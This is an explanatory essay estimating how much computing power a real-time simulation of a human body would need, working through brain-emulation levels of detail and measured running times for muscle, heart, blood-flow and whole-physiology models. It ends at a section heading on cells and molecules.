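# How much computing power it would take to simulate a human body in real time, and what the missing answer does to forecasts based on Moore's Law

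## What is being estimated, and what has to be decided first

Simulating a human body means running a program that calculates how the body's parts change from one moment to the next. Researchers already do this for skeletons, single organs and pieces of brain, but no program covers a whole person down to the cells. People who want to know when one could do so in real time tend to reason from the history of computer hardware. Their forecasts combine the amount of computing the simulation needs with a trend in how much computing a given sum of money buys. The forecast date is the year in which that sum would buy enough computing to run the simulation.

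Decades of price and performance records support the trend, but the computing power needed is much less certain. There is no accepted figure for a human body, because nobody has established how much of the body's detail a program can leave out, and most of the careful estimates cover only the brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) assumed that accurate behaviour requires the brain and only some parts of the body. They left the body out of their computing totals because they expected it to add only a small fraction. That is reasonable if the simulated body only has to send signals to a brain, but not if the simulation must include every liver cell.

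### The counting rule

Engineers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.2 × 1.5, and a machine that does a million of them each second runs at 10⁶ FLOP/s. Estimates in this field differ so much that authors compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is three orders of magnitude more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

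A simulation runs in real time when one second of simulated life takes one second of computer time. The FLOP/s it needs to do so is its requirement, and the general rule for estimating it is a multiplication:

requirement = number of things tracked × FLOP per update × updates per second

For example, a program might simulate a row of 1,000 cells, storing two state variables (quantities that it updates) for each cell, a voltage and a calcium concentration. If the time step, the interval of simulated time between updates, is one millisecond, the program updates each cell 1,000 times per simulated second. If each update of both variables takes 20 FLOP, running in real time requires 1,000 × 20 × 1,000, or 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. A computer that runs at 4 × 10⁶ FLOP/s would take five seconds to simulate one second, a slowdown factor of 5.

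Now suppose whole cells turn out to be too coarse, and the programmer divides each one into 100 pieces. Signals cross a small piece in less time than a large one, so the time step may have to shrink too, say to a tenth of a millisecond. The requirement rises a hundredfold from the extra pieces and tenfold from the extra updates, to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The whole increase comes from changing the level of detail, meaning the smallest kind of thing the program tracks, while the row of cells stays the same.

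Different parts of a body can run at different levels and speeds, in which case the programmer applies the rule to each part and adds up the results. Slow processes need little computing power, even when there are many of them. If the 1,000 cells share a blood supply with 2,000 dissolved substances, each needing 20 FLOP once a second, the blood adds 40,000 FLOP/s, or 0.2% of the original figure for the cells.

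For networks of neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom use a version of the rule that separates two kinds of work. The cost of one simulated second is

c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the number of electrical pulses (spikes) each neuron fires per second, and p its number of connections. Updating a neuron costs c_U and delivering one spike costs c_P. With one spike a second, 10,000 connections and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries per second. An update costs more than a delivery, so the first term is the larger, and a shorter time step pushes the total up steeply.

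The hardware half of the forecast is usually called Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement in computing. A trend's tenfold time is the number of years a hardware measure takes to improve by a factor of ten. Doubling every two years gives a tenfold time of about 6.6 years. Each factor of ten by which the estimated requirement is wrong therefore moves the forecast date by one tenfold time. In the toy example, cutting up the cells raised the requirement by a factor of 1,000, which moves the date back by about twenty years on this trend.

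### Five tasks under one name

"Simulate a human body" could be a request for several quite different programs, and they have different tests of success.

Someone who studies walking or designs car seats wants a simulated skeleton that moves realistically. The simulation succeeds if its joint angles and forces match laboratory measurements of real people. It doesn't need to include cells, and it may not need nerves. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a walking model with 54 muscles whose makers used it to find the gait that uses the least energy, without simulating a nervous system to control it.

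Predicting a drug's effect requires simulating other parts of the body and using another test. The natural test is whether the program correctly predicts clinical measurements, such as the drug's hourly concentration in the blood or the change in heart rhythm, for patients whose data the modellers did not use. How much biology the program must include depends on the drug. A drug that acts on a single type of channel in heart cells might need a detailed model of the heart and a crude model of everything else. Some quantities need very little detail. Sandberg and Bostrom note, for example, that relatively simple models already reproduce blood oxygenation accurately.

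A body can also be simulated to serve a simulated brain. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a body program that turns the brain's motor signals into muscle contractions or movements, exchanges the effects with a simulated environment, and sends back sensory signals, perhaps along with facts about the body's state such as the glucose level. In their terms, an adequate body simulation gives the brain enough signals of the right kind to function and act, while a convincing one feels nearly or wholly like the original body. To simulate eating, an adequate body might need only a simple nutrient model that produces hunger and its relief. A convincing one could need a fine-grained physical model of the food in the mouth, since the sensation of taste mixes flavour with smell and texture. They think early brain emulations need only an adequate body.

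Copying a particular person is an even stricter goal, because simulating a generic human would not meet it. Sandberg and Bostrom separate a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual one, whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's and which keeps most of that person's memories and skills. They also list harder criteria, such as whether the copy could do the person's job or fool their friends, whether it would have experiences, and whether it would be the same person. They set these aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

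The last task, reproducing every molecule, is the only one that doesn't require somebody to choose what to leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom think that simulating every particle in a brain would plausibly suffice even if unusual quantum theories of the mind were true, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, an update on the field seventeen years after the Oxford report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out that programs which follow individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of simulated time, and a few microseconds on the best machines. Channels in a cell's membrane can take milliseconds or seconds to operate. They conclude that simulating even one neuron at this level for any useful length of time currently looks unrealistic.

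### Matching the outputs or the causes

A program can easily imitate a heart that beats 70 times a minute by printing "beat" every 0.857 seconds. Another program might produce the same rhythm by calculating the currents that flow through the heart's pacemaker cells. For a heart at rest, the two outputs would be identical. If a drug blocked one of those currents, the second program could calculate the effect on the heart rate, but the first would still print 70 beats a minute.

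The field distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In ordinary speech, and in most of the literature on bodies, "simulation" covers both. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal version, a system with state x(t) and input I moves to its next state by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs within a tolerance when it has the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

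Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation of that brain would either recall the memory or report that there was none.

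This choice affects the requirement because imitating outputs can take much less computation. A surrogate model is a program, often a trained neural network, that predicts a detailed model's results with less computation. If one used 10,000 FLOP instead of 2 × 10⁷ to predict the state of the row of 1,000 cells after a second, it would save a factor of 2,000, though one could trust it only in conditions like those of its training. Brain-equivalent compute likewise depends only on outputs. It is the FLOP/s sufficient to perform tasks as well as a human brain by any method, and it could be 10¹⁵ even if copying the brain's cells took 10²².

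The strict definition is hard to meet for real brains because even networks of three neurons can be chaotic. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states drift apart until they have nothing in common, so a model with even a slight error won't match the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that the brain works despite its own noise, and they propose a softer standard that tolerates errors smaller than that noise. If a neuron gives between 8 and 12 spikes when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, a model that gives 11 is within the neuron's own range. A copy that met this standard would follow one of the courses the original could have taken.

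The noise criterion also limits how precisely a program must store its numbers. Field recordings from brain tissue, which pick up the summed activity of many neurons, commonly fluctuate by millivolts over a background noise of tens of microvolts. Seven or eight binary digits can hold that ratio of about a hundred to one. The criterion cannot determine how much detail a simulation needs, so somebody still has to build models at different levels of detail and test which ones meet the criterion.

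### The levels of detail

The usual list of levels of detail comes from the Oxford report, where Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop. The levels run from coarse to fine, and each one from level 5 to level 10 adds something to the level before it.

1. Computational module: high-level information processing, as in classic AI, with no neurons.
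2. Brain region connectivity: each region as one unit, wired to the others by a map common to the species.
3. Analog network population model: groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time.
4. Spiking neural network: single neurons, the spikes they fire, and the changing state of their synapses (the connections between them).
5. Electrophysiology: the channels in the cell membrane, with the ion concentrations, currents and voltages.
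6. Metabolome: concentrations of metabolites and of the neurotransmitters that carry signals between cells.
7. Proteome: concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are.
8. States of protein complexes: how proteins fit together into larger machinery.
9. Distribution of complexes: where in the cell that machinery sits, and the cell's internal geometry.
10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules: the position of each molecule, or a mechanical model of them all.
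11. Quantum: quantum interactions in and between molecules.

Two common kinds of neuron model fall at levels 4 and 5. A point neuron treats the whole cell as a single unit, with perhaps two state variables. A compartment model divides the cell into electrically connected pieces, so a model with five pieces and the same two variables in each has ten variables in total. The list describes brains, but its finer levels would fit a kidney nearly as well, since kidney cells also have metabolites, proteins and molecules. The coarse levels would become organs and regions of tissue.

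The computing power required grows very fast further down the list, but the understanding a programmer needs tends to shrink, because the mechanics of molecules are well known and what a brain region computes mostly isn't. A team that does not know which features matter can include more of them and use more hardware, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need a finer level than later ones.

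A simulation can stop above the most detailed level only if the finer detail has no separate influence on what happens at larger scales. Physicists call this scale separation. Light in a laser follows large-scale rules, so a program can simulate it without tracking single atoms. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep altering large ones, so the scales don't separate. Whether the brain is more like the laser or the fluid is an empirical question, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation at any level. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision, which gives reason to doubt that level 3, which averages over single neurons, is detailed enough.

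### Whether a brain needs its own body

There is also a dispute about how much of the original body a copy of a person must include. Zanichelli and colleagues present both sides.

Three considerations favour simulating a person's original body. First, sensory or motor deprivation appears to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. Second, a person's reflexes and practised movements are adjusted, in the spinal cord as well as the brain, to the length of their limbs, the distribution of their mass and the pull of their muscles. Those skills might be useless in a different body. Third, hormones and metabolites act on the brain all the time, so a person's usual temperament and drives may depend on an internal environment that a generic body would lack.

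Zanichelli and colleagues reply, relying largely on a 2022 work by McKenzie, that identity resides in the brain. On this view, hormones and moods produce passing states, while the brain's structure and dynamics hold the long-term memories and traits that make someone who they are. People lose limbs and organs, or receive an artificial cochlea, and remain themselves. The brain's sensory and motor areas also form orderly maps of the body, which gives engineers a plausible place to connect a substitute body. A generic body would then be enough, provided the emulated brain can adapt to it.

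The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Deprivation shows that a brain needs some body, but not that it needs its original one. Amputation is good evidence that identity survives the loss of part of the body, but not that skills do, because amputees have to relearn a great deal. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar distinction about the spinal cord. People with spinal injuries keep their personal identity, so a generic cord might be enough, but the emulated person could spend months of subjective time essentially paralysed while brain and cord adjusted to each other. A map of the fruit fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. This gives some support to the defenders of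 the body, because it is evidence against treating the brain as the sole controller, at least in flies, but it does not show that a fly needs its own particular limbs.

The dispute matters little for a hardware forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human spinal cord has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, and they call the extra load negligible. Body chemistry involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and simulating them would take little computing power because their levels mostly change no faster than once a second. If the brain also responds to the details of how proteins interact, the simulation would have to include some 650,000 interactions. But the main difficulty in reproducing the original body would be measuring it, which would have to be done separately for each person.

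### Why no experiment has settled the level

At the 2007 Oxford workshop, the organisers took an informal poll on what level of detail whole brain emulation requires. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Much of the later discussion starts from that range, although it only records the opinions of people at a meeting.

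Sandberg and Bostrom also described an experiment that could replace opinion about how much detail is needed. Researchers would build a reference model at the finest level possible, then remove detail step by step and note when the behaviour of interest starts to change. Nobody has been able to do this for a whole brain, because the reference model needs data that do not exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no laboratory has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, at sampling rates usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Researchers very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and the wiring maps mostly lack the molecular information needed to determine a synapse's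 properties.

With data this thin, a failed model is hard to interpret. It may have left out something essential, such as the hormones, or it may have included everything essential but used the wrong values for some of its thousands of parameters. Different sets of values can produce nearly the same output, and passive recordings are often not enough to distinguish them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and compare the effects in the animal and the model.

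Successful simulations can also mislead, as a dispute over a simulated fly showed in 2026. In March, the company Eon Systems released a video of the fly walking toward food, stopping to groom itself and eating. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a network of about 140,000 point neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain, that exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds with a generic fly body of 87 joints. Only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain affected the body, and controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate fly movements handled the rest of the control. The simulation largely lacked hormonal changes, learning and internal states such as hunger. Judged only by lifelike behaviour, point neurons and a wiring map would still seem sufficient to simulate a fly.

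Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had been working since the previous December on attaching a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, and Eon's video prompted them to hurry out a preprint. They used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success, to train a network connecting the worm's motor neurons to the fly's leg muscles. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that the fly walked, and that other neuroscientists said a random network might have made it walk too. Walking is therefore very weak evidence that a model has the right level of detail, or even that it represents the right animal's nervous system. Eon's own account had already warned against reading its demonstration as proof that structure alone is sufficient.

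The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with ready-made gaits hides the brain model's mistakes. It wants researchers to compare the model's internal activity with that of a living fly, but concedes that the field has no agreed criteria for success. In September 2026 the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined new demonstrations, including a fly brain that appeared to play a video game. He found that most of those whose source he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The game-playing model's creator said that it had overtrained on one track and failed on others.

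Existing tests of internal activity are coarse. In a benchmark that Zanichelli and colleagues consider among the most advanced, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and must predict the next 30 seconds. The recordings contain one sample per second, but spikes last about a millisecond. A model could therefore score well without predicting any spike correctly, and the benchmark could not use spikes to distinguish level 4 from level 3.

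Zanichelli and colleagues recommend gathering wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details a faithful emulation of these animals can omit. They call the hardware requirement "radically uncertain" until this is done. In the 2008 roadmap, the figures for a human brain alone span twenty-eight orders of magnitude between level 3 and level 10. An answer for the worm would be a real advance, but it wouldn't establish whether an emulation of a human brain or liver could omit the same details.

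## Counting the operations for muscles, blood and organs

Engineers have built and timed simulations of muscles, hearts and arteries, so an estimate for these parts of the body can start from measured running times. The computing speed needed for real time is the machine's speed multiplied by the number of seconds it takes to simulate one second. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, though, and many programs reach only a small fraction of it, so using the peak gives an upper limit on the arithmetic the simulation involves.

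### Bones and muscles

A moving body takes the least computing power to simulate when it is modeled as rigid bones pulled by muscles, with each muscle treated as a line along which a force acts. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2004 model of this general kind, for uses such as ergonomics testing, with 200 bones and over 300 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). It ran on a normal workstation. By the counting rule, even if each degree of freedom took 10,000 FLOP per update, at 1,000 updates a second, the total would be 300 × 10,000 × 1,000, or 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, which is roughly what a single processor of the period could do.

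A muscle modelled as a line can exert the right force at the elbow, but it has no bulk. Real muscles bulge as they shorten and press on each other, and modellers who use lines have to add obstacles for the lines to wrap around. Teran, Sifakis and colleagues (2005), in *Creating and Simulating Skeletal Muscle from the Visible Human Data Set*, simulated 30 muscles of the arm and shoulder as solids instead. They took the shapes from images of an adult man's body in slices a millimetre apart and filled them with about ten million tetrahedra (four-cornered blocks). At each step, their method calculates the stress in each block, including the pull of its fibres, then adds up the forces on the corners and moves the corners accordingly. To save time, they calculated the mechanics on a coarser lattice of identical blocks, which permits a longer time step, and moved the detailed shapes with it.

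Sandberg and Bostrom scaled this up to a whole body. By their account the simulation had one million tetrahedra, presumably in the coarser lattice, and took 240 seconds per frame on a processor of a few GFLOP/s (1 GFLOP/s is 10⁹ FLOP/s). A person has about 600 muscles, 20 times as many as Teran's group simulated. They concluded that a complete body would need on the order of a hundred TFLOP/s, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. They gave no frame rate, although the answer depends on it:

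requirement = 20 × 240 seconds × processor speed × frames per simulated second

| Frames per simulated second | If the processor did 1 GFLOP/s | If it did 3 GFLOP/s | If it did 6 GFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34 TFLOP/s | 101 TFLOP/s | 202 TFLOP/s |
| 24 (film) | 115 TFLOP/s | 346 TFLOP/s | 691 TFLOP/s |
| 30 | 144 TFLOP/s | 432 TFLOP/s | 864 TFLOP/s |
| 60 | 288 TFLOP/s | 864 TFLOP/s | 1,728 TFLOP/s |

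The estimate of 100 TFLOP/s is consistent with the standard film rate of 24 frames a second if the processor actually achieved 1 GFLOP/s. If it achieved 3 GFLOP/s, the estimate matches only about seven frames a second. The calculation should use the frame rate Teran's group used, because that determines how much simulated time each 240 seconds of computing produced. At 24 frames a second, their simulated arm ran 5,760 times slower than a real one.

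The factor of 20 is also rough, because it depends on the average muscle elsewhere needing as many blocks as one in the arm, and thigh muscles are much bigger. Halving the width of the blocks would raise the requirement from 100 TFLOP/s to about 1,600, because there would be eight times as many blocks and, in methods of this type, roughly twice as many time steps.

A more serious limitation is that Teran and colleagues prescribed the movement of the bones, which then drove the muscles. This shows how flesh changes shape during a movement, but in a body that serves a simulated brain, the muscles would have to move the bones. The extra arithmetic would probably be small because the skeleton is rigid. Getting such a body to stand up is harder, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a new emulation might need time to learn how.

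### The surroundings

A simulated person also needs something to see and touch. Sandberg and Bostrom go through the senses one at a time to describe an environment that the person could hardly distinguish from reality.

Of the senses, vision needs the most computing power. One estimate is that producing realistic images 30 times a second, by tracing large numbers of random light paths, would take 518 to 1,037 TFLOP/s. This may be too high, because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view and a program could calculate the rest coarsely. For hearing, solving the equations of air vibration in a room two metres each way takes up to 16 TFLOP/s, and this figure grows with the room's volume. Objects that make sounds when they collide add about 0.5 GFLOP/s for each point on their surfaces, so a cup with 1,000 points adds half a TFLOP/s. Touch may need thousands of updates a second, but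 only where something meets the skin, and balance needs almost no computation.

Their total for the environment is several hundred TFLOP/s, assuming some savings on vision. Muscles and environment together would then need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They call the environment's share a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs. That is true for most of their levels of detail, but at level 3, which averages over groups of neurons, their figure for the brain is only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the environment's share is no longer minuscule.

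### The heart

The body described so far has no working organs. Of these, the heart has attracted some of the most ambitious simulations, partly because its rhythm can kill people and partly because many drugs disturb it. A wave of voltage crosses the heart muscle at each beat and makes the cells contract. Modellers usually describe the wave with the monodomain equation, which Zhou, Balmus and colleagues (2025), in *TorchCor*, write as

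χ(C_m ∂V/∂t + I_ion(V, u)) = ∇·(σ∇V) + χ I_stim, with ∂u/∂t = g(V, u)

V is the voltage across the cell membrane, and C_m is the membrane's capacity to store charge. I_ion is the current through the membrane's channels, and the state variables u describe the condition of those channels. The term with σ, the tissue's conductivity, describes how the voltage spreads to neighbouring tissue. I_stim is an outside stimulus, and χ is the area of membrane per unit of volume.

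At each time step, Zhou and colleagues' program first updates the channels at every point of the mesh. This work is easy to divide among processors because the points can be updated independently. The program then solves for all the voltages together, since each depends on its neighbours. It starts from an estimate and refines it until the error is small enough, so the FLOP per step varies with how accurate the first estimate was.

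The time step is a matter of judgement. *svMultiPhysics* (2026), which simulated the ventricles of a patient with congenital heart disease, used 0.1 milliseconds. A standard accuracy test on a small block of tissue, which Zhou and colleagues also ran, uses 0.005 milliseconds. Using the shorter step for a whole heart would require 200,000 updates a second instead of 10,000, or 20 times as many for the same biological model.

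In 2012, Cardioid, a heart simulation program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) and IBM, nearly reached real time on Sequoia, then among the world's fastest supercomputers. *DOE researchers advance scientific computing with record-setting simulations*, an article from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), reports that Cardioid took 67.2 seconds to simulate 60 seconds of heartbeat, running at nearly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The slowdown factor was 1.12, so real time would require about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This estimate is based on the speed the program achieved, so it avoids the peak-speed problem.

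The laboratory's slides let us check that figure against the counting rule. According to LLNL's *SCC webinar Cardioid intro* (2021), each heart has 400 million elements and about 20 variables per element, and a simulated second takes 50,000 to 100,000 time steps. That makes 2 to 4 × 10¹³ element updates per simulated second, at 340 to 670 FLOP each, which is a plausible count for 20 variables with complicated equations. The elements were also about as small as they could be without being smaller than a cell. In *Towards real-time simulation of cardiac electrophysiology in a human heart*, Richards, Glosli and colleagues compare the resolution to the length of a heart muscle cell.

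Much of the final run's speed probably came from better software. The team's earlier paper, *Toward real-time modeling of human heart ventricles at cellular resolution* (2012), projected 8 to 10 heartbeats per minute of computing, at 8 to 11 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a beat lasts about a second, the final run simulated about 54 beats per minute at hardly more FLOP/s. Unless the mesh had changed, the programmers had cut the arithmetic per beat about fivefold. *Simulating human cardiac electrophysiology on clinical time-scales* (Niederer, Mitchell and colleagues, 2011) had reported a human heart simulation that ran 240 times slower than real time. Its program scaled up to 16,384 processor cores, while Sequoia had 96 times as many.

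Cardioid's record simulation covered only the heart's electrical activity, so the simulated heart did not contract or pump blood. The laboratory has since expanded the package with programs for the heart's mechanics and for the electrocardiogram on the body surface, as LLNL's *Redesign of Cardioid's Heartbeat Simulation Brings Code One Step Closer* (2019) describes. It has also adapted the heartbeat code to graphics processors for uses such as drug screening.

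Adding contraction takes a lot of computing time on ordinary machines. *Influence of cellular mechano-calcium feedback in numerical models of cardiac electromechanics* (2025) reports that simulating two heartbeats on 72 cores took almost 62 hours with the monodomain equation and 3 hours and 8 minutes with an eikonal model. An eikonal model calculates when the electrical wave arrives at each point and fills in the voltage afterwards. If a beat lasts one second, the simulations ran about 111,000 and 5,600 times slower than real time.

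The saving can be even larger when only the electrical activity matters. *An efficient end-to-end computational framework* (2025) fitted models of the atria, the heart's upper chambers, to 50 patients. Simulating one wave through both atria and the resulting electrocardiogram took about 19 minutes with the full equation. The eikonal version took about one second, though the paper also gives a figure of 27 seconds. The full equation needs a fine mesh because the front of the wave is thin, while the eikonal version can use a coarser one. The eikonal version can be used to study a normal beat, but a basic one is poorly suited to rhythms in which the wave circles back into tissue it has just crossed. These include some of the most dangerous arrhythmias, so studying sudden death may require the full equation.

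### Blood

Simulating blood flow takes more computation than simulating the heart's electrical activity, at least at fine resolution. *Lagrangian analysis of turbulent blood flow in the human left heart* (2025) follows blood through the left atrium, left ventricle and aorta of a healthy 44-year-old man, using shapes from a CT scan. A single heartbeat takes about 30 hours to simulate on two NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, which is 108,000 times slower than real time at 60 beats a minute. The two processors have a combined peak of roughly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in double precision, so running the simulation in real time would take at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

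*Massively Parallel Models of the Human Circulatory System* (Randles, Draeger and colleagues, 2015) simulated every artery wider than a millimetre, using a scan of one person. The program, HARVEY, represents blood as imaginary particles on a regular grid. At each step, the particles collide at the grid points and then move to neighbouring points. In an early test, flow patterns in a simulated aorta closely matched those of real fluid in a 3D-printed copy, according to Duke University's *Supercomputer Simulates Whole-Body Blood Flow* (2016). The model leaves out veins, capillaries and individual blood cells.

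With grid points 20 micrometres apart, simulating one heartbeat takes about a million time steps. Each step took 0.17 seconds on all 1.57 million cores of Sequoia, so a heartbeat would take about 47 hours, which is 170,000 times slower than real time. Cardioid ran at nearly real time on the same machine.

Two estimates of the requirement based on these measurements differ by a factor of several hundred. Randles and colleagues report 509 billion points of fluid for a finer grid, with 9-micrometre spacing, and scaling by volume gives about 46 billion at 20 micrometres. If updating a point takes some 200 FLOP, a typical figure for this method, real time requires 46 billion × 1 million × 200, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Multiplying Sequoia's peak speed by the slowdown factor instead gives 3 × 10²¹. This second figure is higher because the machine ran well below its peak speed, partly because some processors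 had far more work than others and the rest had to wait. The published processing rate, about 3 × 10¹² points a second, doesn't show which estimate is closer, because the paper seems to have combined figures from two different runs. The rate is eleven times what 46 billion points in 0.17 seconds would give, but it matches processing the finer grid's 509 billion points in that time.

Resolution matters even more here than for muscle, because in this method the time step shrinks with the square of the spacing. Halving the spacing requires 8 times as many grid points and 4 times as many time steps, or 32 times the work. Going from 20 to 9 micrometres, roughly the size of a red blood cell, would raise the estimate from 10¹⁹ to about 5 × 10²⁰. Randles and colleagues say that the calculated values for pressure and the drag of blood on artery walls converge only when the spacing is 20 micrometres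 or finer.

A bigger computer might not bring this simulation to real time. At a million steps per heartbeat, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long it takes to send a message between two parts of a supercomputer. When Randles and colleagues used twelve times as many processors, the program ran only 5.2 times faster. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would not account for this obstacle.

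| Simulation | Level of detail | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, electrical (Niederer and colleagues) | detailed cell models in a realistic heart shape | up to 16,384 cores | 240 |
| Heart, electrical (Cardioid, ALCF) | 400 million elements | Sequoia, 1.57 million cores | 1.12 |
| Heart, electrical and mechanical | eikonal wave | 72 cores | about 5,600 |
| Heart, electrical and mechanical | monodomain wave | 72 cores | about 111,000 |
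| Blood in the left heart | shapes from a CT scan | two A100 processors | 108,000 |
| Arteries over 1 mm (Randles and colleagues) | 20-micrometre grid | Sequoia, 1.57 million cores | about 170,000 |

Randles's laboratory now builds digital twins, models of one patient's circulation that it keeps updating with new data. ISC High Performance's *CONNECTING THE DOTS* describes a framework that uses readings from wearable devices to simulate millions of heartbeats over weeks or months. At the 2015 program's speed of 47 hours a beat, a million beats would take more than 5,000 years, so the framework cannot be calculating every beat the same way.

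### Every organ in 8,000 variables

Physiologists have simulated the whole body for decades, using models that contain hardly any anatomy. Many of these descend from Arthur Guyton's model of the circulation, which connects blood pressure to the body's balance of salt and water. One descendant, HumMod, has about 8,000 variables, according to *Validation of an integrative mathematical model of dehydration and rehydration*. *The Creation of Surrogate Models for Fast Estimation of Complex Model Outcomes* describes its 14 organ systems, which interact through the blood, nerves and hormones.

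In HumMod, a pressure difference and a resistance determine the blood flow through an organ such as the liver. Nerves, hormones and local oxygen can change the resistance. The program doesn't use the liver's shape or the position of any cell in it, so it needs very little computing. If every variable took 100 FLOP per update and the program updated all of them 1,000 times a second, which is far more often than necessary for most hormones, the total would be 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Cardioid needed more than ten million times as much to simulate the electrical activity of the heart alone.

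HumMod can simulate things that Cardioid can't, such as how going without water affects blood pressure. Its accuracy is harder to judge. Its makers calibrated it to behave like a healthy man of 37, and *In silico trial of baroreflex activation therapy* reports that it accurately reproduces both short-term and long-term responses. The same paper says that the modelled response to one heart hormone is based on experiments on dogs and rats, and that the modelled effects of the nerves to the kidney are also based on animal data. *Thoroughly Calibrated Modular Agent-Based Model of the Human Cardiovascular and Renal Systems* calls Guyton's original model revolutionary but hard to use in research, because it is complex, lacks a complete description and contains some misconceptions.

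### Why the organs don't simply add up

The requirements for each organ can't simply be added together, because each organ model replaces the rest of the body with fixed inputs. HARVEY, for instance, has no heart, so Randles and colleagues impose a pulsating flow where blood enters the arteries and a constant pressure where it leaves. In a complete body, a heart model would have to supply that flow, which would depend on the resistance of the arteries. That resistance depends on nerves and hormones that respond to the pressure.

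When two models depend on each other, their results have to be consistent. One way to ensure this is to run both for a step, exchange results, and repeat the step until the results stop changing. If this takes five rounds, the step takes five times as many operations. Even a teaching model with 26 variables, which *The Creation of Surrogate Models* also uses, has to find the point at which the heart pumps out as much blood as the veins return at every time step.

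Organs also work at very different speeds. Heart cells change voltage within milliseconds, many hormones act over hours, and arteries stiffen over decades. A program can save computing by updating the kidneys less often than the heart and giving them the average pressure over, say, ten heartbeats. This works as long as single beats make no difference to the kidneys. It can fail when a slow change triggers a fast one. For example, the kidneys control potassium in the blood, and too much of it can disrupt the heart's rhythm within a few beats. The heart then sends the kidneys less blood, and an average over the whole episode could hide the cause.

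Simulating 40 years of ageing in real time would take 40 years. To finish within a month, the computer would have to run 480 times faster than real time, which would raise the computing power required by the same factor.

Letting the parts of the model affect each other does not have to make the total enormous. In the heart study on 72 cores, letting the muscle's stretching affect the calcium in its cells raised the computing time by 4%, from just under 62 hours to about 64.5. Repeating the calculation five times at each step to make the parts agree would shift a forecast by less than the time computing power takes to grow tenfold. The choice between HumMod's liver and a fine-mesh liver matters far more.

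Getting the programs to work together is also a practical problem. Huertas-Migueláñez, Mora and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation environment and graphical visualization environment*, described communication between physiological models in different programming languages as unresolved, and built a system to connect such models for research on lung disease. *Virtual Patients and Sensitivity Analysis of the Guyton Model* said that many challenges remained to building a truly integrative model of human physiology. Both papers are more than a decade old, and software has improved since, but faster processors would not have solved either problem.

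Sandberg and Bostrom's published total for a complete body, a hundred TFLOP/s, counts only muscles. Scaling up Cardioid's heart simulation gives a crude figure for the organs. A heart weighs about 300 grams and a body about 70 kilograms, so simulating all the body's tissue in the same detail would take about 230 times as much computing, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is too high for fat and bone, which carry no fast electrical waves and could use much longer time steps. It also leaves out blood flow, which would add about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if the arteries were simulated on HARVEY's 20-micrometre grid. A designer who wanted to save computing would therefore simplify the arteries first. Researchers who simulate large regions of the circulation usually treat an artery as a one-dimensional pipe or a single resistance, and that may well be enough for delivering oxygen to a simulated brain.

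## Counting the operations for cells and molecules

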